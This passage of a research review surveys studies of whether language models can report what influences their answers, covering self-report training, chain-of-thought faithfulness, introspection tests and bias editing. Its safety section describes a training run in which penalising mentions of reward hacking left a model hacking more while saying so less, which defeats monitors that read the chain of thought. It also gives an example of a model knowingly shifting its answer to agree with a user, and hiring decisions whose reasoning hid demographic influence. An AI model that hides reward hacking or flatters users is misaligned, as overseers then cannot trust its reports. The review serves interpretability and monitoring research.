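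### Stating the weights behind a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, started with preferences whose strength they had set themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 fictional agents, such as Macbeth buying a condo. Each agent had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, and always took the option with the higher total

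$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the option's value on attribute *i*, converted to a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 60 for floor area and −80 for ceiling height, and the other attributes are equal. A condo that scores 0.9 and 0.8 gets 54 − 64, or −10, and loses to one that scores 0.5 and 0.2 and gets 14. The models saw 50 choices per agent but never the weights.

The researchers then inferred from 5,000 new choices how heavily each model was actually weighing each attribute. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The table shows how well the stated weights correlated with the inferred ones.

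| Preferences and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, stated by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random preferences, after learning to choose by them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random preferences, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

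The models could therefore state their new preferences moderately well before they were trained to. For the third row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on the correct weights for half of the agents, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. After this training, GPT-4o's reports accounted for 55% of the variation in the weights, up from 29%. The highest correlation the researchers know of from a similar test of people is about 0.80.

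The last two rows concern 100 new agents, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, for whom the models had learned no special preferences. The improvement is as large for these agents, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because many people could guess what a language model thinks Jean Valjean wants from a cereal, while nobody could guess Macbeth's random weights from common sense. Training on reports may also have taught the models how to spread their answers over the scale. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models were introspecting, since learning to make the choices might also have disposed them to give matching descriptions.

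A correlation also ignores the overall size of the weights. A model that reported every weight at half its true size would still score 1. Its reports would show which attributes matter most, but not how much to subtract to correct for one that shouldn't matter. The question also listed the five attributes, so a lender using this method to learn about the postcode would have to ask about it.

### The correlation between influence and mention

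A free explanation requires more of the model, which has to pick out the influential cue from everything else in the prompt. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to mention a cue when it had changed their answer and to leave it out otherwise (*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, July 2026). The cue was either a single inserted word, as in "Jordan *secretly* stayed late at the office", or somebody's opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as a remark that the user's teacher had chosen C.

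Each cued prompt gets two labels. Influence is 1 if adding the cue changed the answer, and mention is 1 if the explanation contains the cue. The score is the correlation between the two over the whole set of prompts. Suppose a model explains its answers to 100 cued prompts with these results:

| | Cue mentioned | Cue not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Cue changed the answer | *a* = 40 | *b* = 10 |
| Cue did not change the answer | *c* = 7 | *d* = 43 |

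For yes-or-no labels, the correlation is

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{1720 - 70}{\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 47 \times 53}} \approx 0.66.$$

A score of 0.66 therefore corresponds to about 83 matching labels out of 100 when half of the cues are influential, as in this study. A model that mentioned every cue would score 0, because *b* and *d* would both be 0, making the numerator 0. GPT-5 mini, which credited suggestions almost indiscriminately in the test by Zhou and colleagues, would score about 0.06 on a balanced set.

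Cheah and colleagues compared supervised training with reinforcement learning. In supervised training, the model learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a given cue had changed its decision. In reinforcement learning, the model saw the cued prompt and its own answer and wrote 16 explanations. Each explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned a cue that had influenced the answer or omitted one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise.

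Supervised training taught the models to detect what influenced them. The paper's text reports that the correlation between Llama's yes-or-no answers and the truth rose from near zero to 0.664 for opinions. That figure is doubtful because it is also Llama's score after reinforcement learning. It doesn't appear in the table of supervised results, where two of Llama's rows seem to be swapped. Qwen's results are clearer. Its correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for inserted words and from −0.05 to 0.59 for opinions.

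But when asked to explain their answers, the supervised models seldom named the cues they could now detect, and often wrote that the word had not affected the decision. A model can detect a cue and still leave it out of its explanation, even with no apparent reason to hide it.

After reinforcement learning, the model's explanations mentioned the cues selectively. The table gives the correlation before and after training, both on new questions from the sets used in training and on two other sets.

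| Model and cue | Same question sets | Other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, inserted words | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen, inserted words | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

Cheah and colleagues' conclusion that the skill generalises well to new data holds mainly for Qwen and opinions. Reports about inserted words hardly improved on the other question sets.

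The difference may come from a shortcut. The model writes its explanation after seeing its answer, and the opinions always favour a wrong option. If the teacher chose C and the answer is C, the teacher's opinion probably changed the answer. Anyone could apply that rule to any set of questions by reading the prompt and the answer. No such rule exists for an inserted adverb, because it doesn't point to an answer.

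The detector also accepts weak disclosures, because it only checks for forms of the inserted word. In one question, the model has to choose what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will do next. The inserted word turned one option into giving directions "in an tutorially organized fashion", and the answer changed. A trained model mentioned in passing that Remy would not worry about being organised in a "tutorially" fashion, and it earned the full reward. Arcuschin and colleagues would not count this influence as verbalized, because the model didn't cite the word as a reason for its choice.

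Transfer between the two kinds of cue was weak. After training on opinions, Llama's score on inserted words rose from 0.05 to 0.18. The paper's text describes this result as transfer from inserted words to opinions, and suggests that arbitrary words force the model to learn a more abstract rule. But according to the paper's table, training on inserted words left Llama's score on opinions almost unchanged (0.04 before, 0.06 after). Qwen showed no clear transfer in either direction.

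Another problem is that the influence labels came from the model before training. If "secretly" swayed the original model but no longer sways the trained one, training still rewards the model for saying that it does. The researchers did not measure how far the model's decisions had drifted. The paper also describes the final test inconsistently. In one passage the test uses the trained model's decisions, and in another it uses the original model's. If the second is right, a high score means that the trained model is good at explaining the original model's decisions, which may differ from its own.

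### Whether reports keep up with the model

Old labels turn out to be less harmful than one might expect. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions of the form "If the cue were removed, how would the answer change?" Their labels also came from the original model and stayed fixed. But they added a second term to the training loss, to hold the model's behaviour near its starting point:

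$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{old report}) + \lambda \, \text{KL}(\text{original answers} \,\|\, \text{current answers}).$$

The KL term is zero when the model gives each answer the same probability that the original model gave it, and it grows as the two models' probabilities move apart. The number λ sets the weight of this term.

The model's behaviour drifted a little anyway, which made it possible to test whether its reports matched its current behaviour or the old labels. Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, and the trained model answers B both ways. Under the old label, removing the hint would change the answer to B, but now it would change nothing. In cases like this, where the old label was no longer true, the model's report matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints in exam questions. The match was 82% for moral judgements of stories from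 Reddit, where the cue was whether the story was presented as the user's own, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request, where the cue was the user's stated role. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. With λ at zero, behaviour drifted further and the reports described the original model better than the current one.

They suspect that the model reuses the computation behind its answer when it writes the report. To test this, they paired questions in which the same hint had different effects, and copied activations from one question to the other at many layers and positions. Copies that moved the answer tended to move the report in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is expected because the question about the report contains the whole original question, so the interesting result is the increase from 0.53, the correlation in the model trained without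 the KL term.

It is less clear how accurate the labels have to be. When the researchers regenerated the labels throughout training and deliberately made some of them wrong, coupling appeared with at least 70% correct and collapsed at 60%. But when they used labels from Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, Qwen's reports still matched its own behaviour better than the behaviour of Llama or the original Qwen, although the accuracy of its reports about itself fell from 88% to 69%. So 70% can't be a general threshold, and another model's mistakes may do less harm than the random, deliberate errors because they follow a pattern.

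The reports also stayed accurate when other training changed the model's behaviour. Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions while training it to report on real ones. It then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from the nonsense questions 90.5% of the time, though it had never seen a report about them. A version that had not learned the nonsense answers did no better than chance. The reports also reflected more realistic changes, such as the increase in sycophancy after training on warm, empathetic conversations.

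These results make Cheah's old labels look less worrying, if something keeps the model's behaviour close to them. The results don't solve the problem of transfer between cues. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on one kind of cue, and the question always named the cue.

### Training the reasoning itself

Many monitors read the chain of thought, so a model that could report a cue only when asked would be of limited help to them. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained the reasoning directly. Like Mayne and colleagues, they judge an explanation by how well it lets another model, here called the simulator, predict the first model's answers. For planted cues, the method works as follows:

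1. Run the model on a question with a cue and on the same question without it.
2. Show the simulator the cued question with the model's reasoning and answer, and have it predict the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's effect. Try up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
4. Train the model towards the successful reasoning and away from the failed version.
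5. Repeat with the updated model, for up to six rounds.

The labels in this method therefore don't stay tied to the original model. Hase and Potts score the reasoning by

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share of influences detected} \times (1 - \text{share of false alarms})}.$$

On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training gpt-oss-120b raised the share of detected influences from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. At a false-alarm rate of exactly 3%, G-mean would have risen from 34% to 92%. The gain was between 31 and 48 points on each of four question sets, and the paper's headline figure is 35 points. A simulator that saw only the model's answers did about as well after the model was trained as before, so the improvement came from the model's reasoning.

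Instructions helped much less than training. The best prompt for Qwen3-235B described the whole test, but the model still scored 25 points below the trained version. Increasing the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b made little difference. Training usually lowered accuracy by 1 or 2 points, a fairly small loss compared with the gain.

The method also worked on planted cues not used in training, raising Qwen3-235B's score on them from 35% to 70%. This is better transfer than Cheah and colleagues found, perhaps because the training covered six cues, though all six pointed toward an answer. In a separate run with four cues that pointed away from an answer, such as a code comment marking an option as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%.

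The gain was also small on ordinary questions. A language model wrote pairs of related questions, for example by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture. Hase and Potts kept pairs where the simulator and the trained model disagreed about the answer, so that the simulator would need the reasoning. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four question sets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from better reasoning. On the other two, the advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3.0 on the other.

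A planted cue is easier to report because one sentence can explain the change, and the model can learn a standard way of admitting it. An answer about minerals depends on many facts, and there may be no short remark that would let a reader work out the answer about gases. Hase and Potts trained separate models for the two tasks and saw no transfer between them. A large gain on planted cues is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would explain an ordinary decision.

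### Accurate disclosure and penalised disclosure

Training that judges a model's written reasoning can also make the model less open. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The run was small and not part of any production model.

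Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, the model continued to mention hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

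If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would become 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% fall in wording therefore probably overstates how far open discussion declined. A monitor that searched for such words would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already listed accidental pressure on the chain of thought as one reason it may become harder to monitor.

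A reward for accuracy works differently from a penalty that depends only on what the model writes. A simplified comparison of that penalty with the reward Cheah and colleagues used shows why.

| Case | Penalty for mentioning the cue | Reward for an accurate report |
|---|---|---|
| Influenced and mentions the cue | −1 | 1 |
| Influenced and silent | 0 | 0 |
| Not influenced and mentions the cue | −1 | 0 |
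| Not influenced and silent | 0 | 1 |

A model influenced by a cue gains a point under the penalty if it stops mentioning the cue, but loses a point under the reward for accuracy. The accuracy reward requires a counterfactual test of whether the cue influenced the model, because the text alone doesn't show this when the model leaves the cue out.

Rewarding accurate reports still trains the model's words, so the model learns to write whatever the detector or the simulator scores highly. Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider it unsafe to train the most advanced models directly on their chains of thought, because it might make them deceptive. They suggest training separate reports instead, and hope this also makes the written reasoning more faithful. That may not happen, since the supervised models could detect a cue but didn't mention it.

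The table also shows why disclosing an influence doesn't remove it. A model gets the same reward for following a cue and admitting it as for not being swayed. In an example from Hase and Potts, a user said she had eaten the last donut, which her husband was saving for the morning, and asked whether this was wrong. She added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b called the matter minor and answered "No". After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would answer "Yes", but then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and again answered "No".

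From the admission, a reader learns that the blinded answer is "Yes" and can use that answer instead. The reports that Guo and colleagues trained also contain the blinded answer. For a known cue, though, deleting the cue and running the model again is simpler and more reliable. Trained reports would be most valuable for cues that nobody has thought to delete, but the evidence that they work for such cues is limited to planted hints much like the ones used in training.

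Developers who want to reduce an influence as well as have the model disclose it need a second training signal. If they penalise the model whenever it reports following a user's opinion, they bring back the incentive not to report it. Rate matching avoids this problem because its reward depends only on the model's answers.

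## Whether a model can observe its own internal states

A model trained on text about how names sway language models can correctly report that an applicant's name may have affected its decision, without observing its own internal states. General knowledge can't reveal an influence peculiar to one model, such as the "and" that changed Qwen's next word, because nobody has written about it. Researchers can find such influences with counterfactual tests, but they have to choose what to test. A model that could observe its own internal states might be able to suggest what to test.

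### Predicting its own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, devised what has become the standard test of privileged access:

1. Collect a model's answers to ordinary prompts. Asked which country comes next after "Laos, Peru, Fiji", it might answer "Togo".
2. Fine-tune the model to answer questions about those answers, such as what the second character of its response would be (here "o"). It has to reply at once, without writing out the response or any reasoning.
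3. Fine-tune a different model on the same facts about the first model.
4. Test both on kinds of prompt left out of the training.

If a model predicts its own answers better than a second model given the same facts does, it must be using something other than those facts. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. The advantage doesn't come from one model being more capable, since GPT-4o also predicted its own answers better (49.4%) than Llama did (36.6%). For GPT-3.5, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points. More data didn't help GPT-4o predict Llama much better, as its accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

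The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed its behaviour on other prompts. Where its answer had changed, the model's prediction of its own answer matched the new one 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%, although it had been given no facts about its new behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself by computing the answer it would give and then identifying the second character. This would give it access to its answer but not to what caused the answer. A model could still detect a cue's influence by simulating its answer with and without the cue, but the models in the study couldn't detect biases towards opinions in their own answers. They also failed at predictions that depend on long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

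A model might also predict its own answers better than another model does just because the two models differ. Llama's prediction of what follows "Laos, Peru, Fiji" will match Llama's answers better than GPT-4o's prediction will, even if neither model inspects its own internal states. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models with closely related ones, including versions that differed only in their random starting weights. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without training any of them to predict itself.

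They measured each model's preference between two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, in two ways. The direct measure is

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2),$$

so a value of 3 means that the model is about 20 times as likely to produce the first sentence. For the other measure, they asked questions such as which sentence is better English and compared the log-probabilities of the two possible replies. If a model has privileged access, its replies should track its own direct preferences better than they track a near twin's.

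The correlation between models' replies and their direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, and it was no higher within a model than between nearly identical models. After the researchers controlled for similarity between models, each model's replies matched its own preferences slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result.

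This is weaker evidence against introspection than it seems, because the questions were about English, not the model. A model asked which sentence is better should answer from its knowledge of grammar, even if it would be more likely to write the other one. But the near twin is a valuable control, and Binder and colleagues did not use a comparison model that similar. Song and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning may explain the earlier success, and GPT-4o's self-predictions were right only 32.6% of the time before fine-tuning.

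### Training a model to describe its own features

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to report on their internals. One task was to describe features, which are directions in a model's activations that respond to a recognisable kind of input. For example, a direction that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might represent city names. The researchers inserted a direction into the model's input in place of a word and trained the model to produce the description of it that an automated method had already found.

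The table shows how well several models described features of Llama-3.1-8B. The first score is a language model's rating of how closely the description matched the known one. The second is the correlation between the activity the description predicts and the real activity, measured on complete activations from ordinary text. Both are multiplied by 100.

| Model giving the description | Features | Complete activations |
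|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, the previous version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Li and colleagues attribute Llama's lead over Qwen and the larger Llama to privileged access. The smaller Llama also reached 71% to 89% of its final performance with only 0.8% of the training examples. But the previous version of Llama did just as well, so any model with similar activations seems to have the advantage. This is the pattern Song and colleagues warned about. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make the related point that a model can more easily read vectors in the format it already uses, while an outside model must first translate them. On this view, the results reflect how the models are built and provide little evidence about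 introspection in the psychological sense.

Li and colleagues' other two tasks tested whether models could predict what would cause an answer to change. In one, the model predicted how an answer would change if activations from "Rome is the capital of" replaced some of those from "Paris is the capital of". Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself 64% of the time after training, and Llama-3.1-8B was right about Qwen 54% of the time. In the other task, an exam question ended with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the model predicted whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. Training raised the share of cases in which Qwen was exactly right about itself from 8.9% to 83.4%. Llama was exactly right about Qwen 58.1% of the time. Before training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, though the researchers had arranged for about half the answers to change.

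Self-simulation could produce much of this advantage. If Qwen would have chosen B anyway, removing the hint doesn't change its answer, so a model that can predict Qwen's unaided answers has most of the information the task requires. Qwen can compute those answers, while Llama can only estimate them. The hint task didn't include a model very similar to Qwen, which might have predicted them almost as well as Qwen itself.

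### Injecting a concept

Another approach is to plant an internal state and ask the model about it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models, using a method called concept injection:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about" a word, such as "dust", and record the activation just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activation for many other words. The remaining vector *v* represents what is distinctive about dust.
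3. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. While the model reads the question and writes its reply, add the vector to its activations at one layer, changing each activation *h* to *h* + α*v*. If *h* is (1.0, 2.0), *v* is (0.5, −0.3) and the strength α is 2, the new activation is (2.0, 1.4).
5. Repeat the question with no injection to measure false alarms.

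Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report. It must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the internal state did. The state must affect the report internally, not through the model reading what it has already written. Finally, the model must represent that it is in this state before it describes it. A vector that pushes a model towards the word "love" could make it write "I am thinking about love" without meeting the last requirement, because the model may have begun the sentence without representing how it would end. Lindsey therefore counted a reply as a success only if the model reported a thought before naming the concept, and named it correctly. He acknowledges that this gives only indirect evidence for the fourth requirement.

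Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and the best injection strength. Selecting the best settings may slightly inflate this rate. None of the production models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

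Many of the failures were denials, and at low injection strengths the model usually reported detecting nothing. In one trial with the concept "ocean", it denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained "calm and undisturbed", so the injection had influenced the denial itself. At high strengths, the concept dominated the replies, and at still higher strengths the replies often became garbled.

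The most capable models in the study, Opus 4 and 4.1, performed best, but among the others, performance had little to do with capability. The base models, which had only been through pretraining, raised many false alarms and did no better with an injection than without one. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also raised many false alarms. The experiments predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they don't cover the models people use now.

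Lindsey ruled out some simple explanations. The vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. The model also detected thoughts at a similar rate (18%) when the prompt allowed it to talk about any concept after answering no, so it wasn't answering yes just to be able to mention the concept. But when Lindsey left out the prompt's explanation and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

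In a more natural experiment, he put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident, but if he injected the vector for bread at a point before the word, the model said it was intentional. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether an output was its own. This check can produce a false report, as it did here, because the model had never chosen the word.

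### The objection that models only detect oddity

Singh and colleagues argue that a model might pass Lindsey's test by noticing that something is odd, without telling whether the oddity is in its internal states or its input. They added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but the activations were unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B could detect concepts injected into their activations, but also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had changed. The researchers then asked the models to choose between a change to the text, a change to their internal states and no change. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the internal change. Gemma mostly chose no change, and Qwen2.5-72B detected almost nothing in either version of the test.

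The version with two options is a little unfair because a prompt about an obsession also changes a model's activations, and a model that noticed this change could only report an injected thought or deny noticing anything. The version with three options is fairer, but it is informative mainly about Llama, because the other two models seldom reported anything. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Claude because its activations are not available outside Anthropic.

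Singh and colleagues also challenged a test in which a model sees labeled sentences and has to label new ones. The labels come from the model's own activations, so success appears to show that the model has access to them. But a simple classifier could predict many of these labels just as well from the words alone, before the model had processed them. When the researchers instead derived the labels from an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell close to the score from always choosing the more common label. The first finding removes the original evidence for introspection. The second is less decisive, since a system might have access to states that are meaningful to it, such as uncertainty, but not to arbitrary combinations of activations.

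Singh and colleagues also raise a conceptual objection, that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A model uses its own activations when it classifies a film review as positive, but nobody calls that introspection. They reserve the word for a second process that takes the model's own processing as its subject. They don't rule out such a process, but they argue that behaviour alone can't establish that it exists, and they ask for evidence from inside the network. Several groups have since tried to provide that evidence.

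### What happens inside the network

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma-3-27B detects an injected concept. Features they call gates promote the answer "No" by default. An injection activates many earlier features, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates. Resetting the main gates to their values without an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depends on largely separate, later parts of the network, so a model can detect a change without identifying it. According to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald found that models often guess a common word such as "apple".

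The ability to answer yes or no correctly appeared only with preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better one. This ability was stronger than the models' ordinary replies suggested. Removing a direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Adding one trained vector to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without any false alarms. A single fixed vector can't contain a new detector for every concept, so it probably made the model more likely to report what it could already detect. Some of the denials in Lindsey's study may therefore come from a trained tendency to say no. Singh and colleagues reply that the circuit could still be detecting oddity.

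In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues designed a test that is harder to pass by guessing. They injected a concept at one of ten words in a prompt, or at none, and the model had to say which word, if any. The text was the same in every case, and only the first token of the reply counted, so no language model had to interpret the answers. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right word 44% to 66% of the time on average, when chance was 10%. With no injection, they correctly answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time. These rates apply to concepts the researchers had selected because the models located them well.

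They also found two small groups of attention heads. Gate heads in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a position, and one or two router heads in a later layer help determine which position it reports. When the researchers copied the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from an injection at a second word, the model named the second word 38% to 40% of the time and the first 3% to 5% of the time.

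Zou and colleagues designed the task partly to answer Singh and colleagues. The models seldom chose the concept word's position when the word itself appeared in the list and nothing was injected, so they weren't just picking out an odd word. Zou and colleagues also reject the contrast between introspection and detecting oddity. By Lindsey's requirements, a model that detects a change inside itself is introspecting, provided its report depends on that change in the right way. This part of the dispute is about how to define introspection, so more experiments of the same kind won't settle it.

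In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues asked how hard it is to locate an injection. They altered OLMo 3 32B's activations for one of nine sentences, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the sentence from the activation where the model would answer. Early in pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was at chance, 11.1%. By the end, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Even before the model had any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. Attention carries traces of an altered sentence to later positions whatever the network has learned, so a model that locates an injection may only be detecting a conspicuous trace.

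The 89.6% came from a base model, whereas Macar and colleagues had found no reliable detection before preference training. The tasks probably explain the difference, because picking the altered sentence out of nine doesn't require a model to detect whether any sentence was altered. Accuracy also depended heavily on where the researchers added the vector, and was only 37.7% at a later layer.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) found that eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters could not detect changes to their own activations. Ferrara altered the activations during ordinary benchmark questions and asked the models whether anything had changed. When a random altered run was compared with a random unaltered one, the altered run received the higher score for "something changed" 50.07% of the time, where chance is 50%. The information was available, since linear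 probes in two models detected the change with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, and a model fine-tuned to report such changes classified all 200 test runs correctly. Macar and colleagues found detection in larger open models, so Ferrara's conclusion that current open-weight models can't introspect on such events is too broad. One of Ferrara's own models always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer carried some information about the change.

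### A planted state and an ordinary influence

Concept injection creates a state that doesn't fit its context. Nothing in Lindsey's prompt was about dust, so activations about dust were out of place. The injected vector can also be very large. It was four times as long as a typical activation in the experiment where OLMo located the altered sentence 89.6% of the time. But a postcode in a loan file should produce activations about that postcode, and if the model has learned to favour applicants from the north, a small shift towards approval is part of its normal processing of northern files. Even a reliable detector of unusual states would therefore not flag it.

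Even a model that could read its activations perfectly could not tell from them alone whether the postcode affected its decision, because the postcode is present in them either way. The postcode's influence also depends on the blinded answer, which the model has not computed. To find the influence, the model has to trace how the postcode's activations contribute to the decision, or simulate the blinded answer. Li and colleagues' hint task comes closest to testing this, but it required training and the question named the hint. Without such training, the models in the Melbourne study often denied that a word had influenced them, even when the question put that word in brackets.

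A model can also report an internal state accurately without observing it. Rubin and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues in which models reported an internal signal accurately by relying on something correlated with it. Song and colleagues raise a similar doubt about an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models then described their code as insecure. The models may have learned to associate such code with such descriptions in pretraining. Researchers could avoid this problem by training a model to have an arbitrary preference, such as one for loan files with an even number of words. They could then ask it an open question about what affects its decisions and see whether it answers better than a nearly identical model that has seen the same decisions.

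## Removing the influence inside the model

Even if a model can't detect that an applicant's race has affected its decision, its activations may encode race in a form that researchers can find and change. If so, they can remove the influence without relying on the model to notice it and without redacting the applicant's file.

### Finding a direction and editing it

The usual method starts with two groups of texts that differ in one concept, such as applications from men and from women. Researchers average the model's activations over each group and subtract one average from the other to get the concept's direction. For example, if an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for men and (1, 2) for women, the difference would be (4, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1.

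The simplest edit, zeroing, removes whatever part of an activation lies along this direction, so (5, 1) becomes (0, 1). Affine concept editing instead moves that part to a neutral value:

$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u,$$

where *v* is the activation, *u* is the direction, ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the activation's position along it, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. Here *b* is (5 + 1)/2, or 3, so (5, 1) becomes (3, 1).

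Both edits give every applicant the same value along the direction, so they hide the difference between men and women equally well. But in this example, zeroing gives every applicant a value slightly past the women's average, on the side away from the men's. If both averages were far from 0, zeroing could also disrupt the later layers by giving them a value they rarely receive. The midpoint is a safer choice, though it may not be the value the model would compute for an applicant whose sex it didn't know.

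*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) traces the idea to earlier work on linear concept erasure, which removed attributes such as gender from the vectors that represent words or whole texts. One such method, LEACE, makes the average vectors for two groups, such as women and men, identical, so that a linear classifier can't tell the groups apart. These methods mostly worked on one summary vector per text. They are harder to apply to a chatbot, which computes an activation for every token, because researchers seldom have labels for each token.

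### A hiring test with a real company in the prompt

Karvonen and Marks used 111 real résumés for IT jobs, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, and the main results are averages over the four. The warnings seemed to work in the simple version of the test, where interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by about 2 percentage points or less.

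The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as Meta's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. When these models reasoned before answering, the gap disappeared, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet took Claude 4 Sonnet's place in that last test, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.)

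Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description was the cause, but the bias was about as large after they removed that language. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), however, found that inclusive language in job advertisements led the models it tested to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led them to favour white ones. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on the employer, and a lender or recruiter who has tested one prompt can't assume that the result holds for another.

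The models' reasoning didn't reveal the problem. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet was 10 to 11 percentage points more likely to interview Black and female candidates, and its decision flipped on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed. Its reasoning on those résumés never mentioned race or gender, even though the prompt included a warning about discrimination. With only 63 résumés, the true rate of such mentions could still be as high as about 5%.

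### Editing race and gender

To find the directions for race and gender, Karvonen and Marks used 116 short scenarios written by a language model, not the résumés. The procedure at each layer is as follows:

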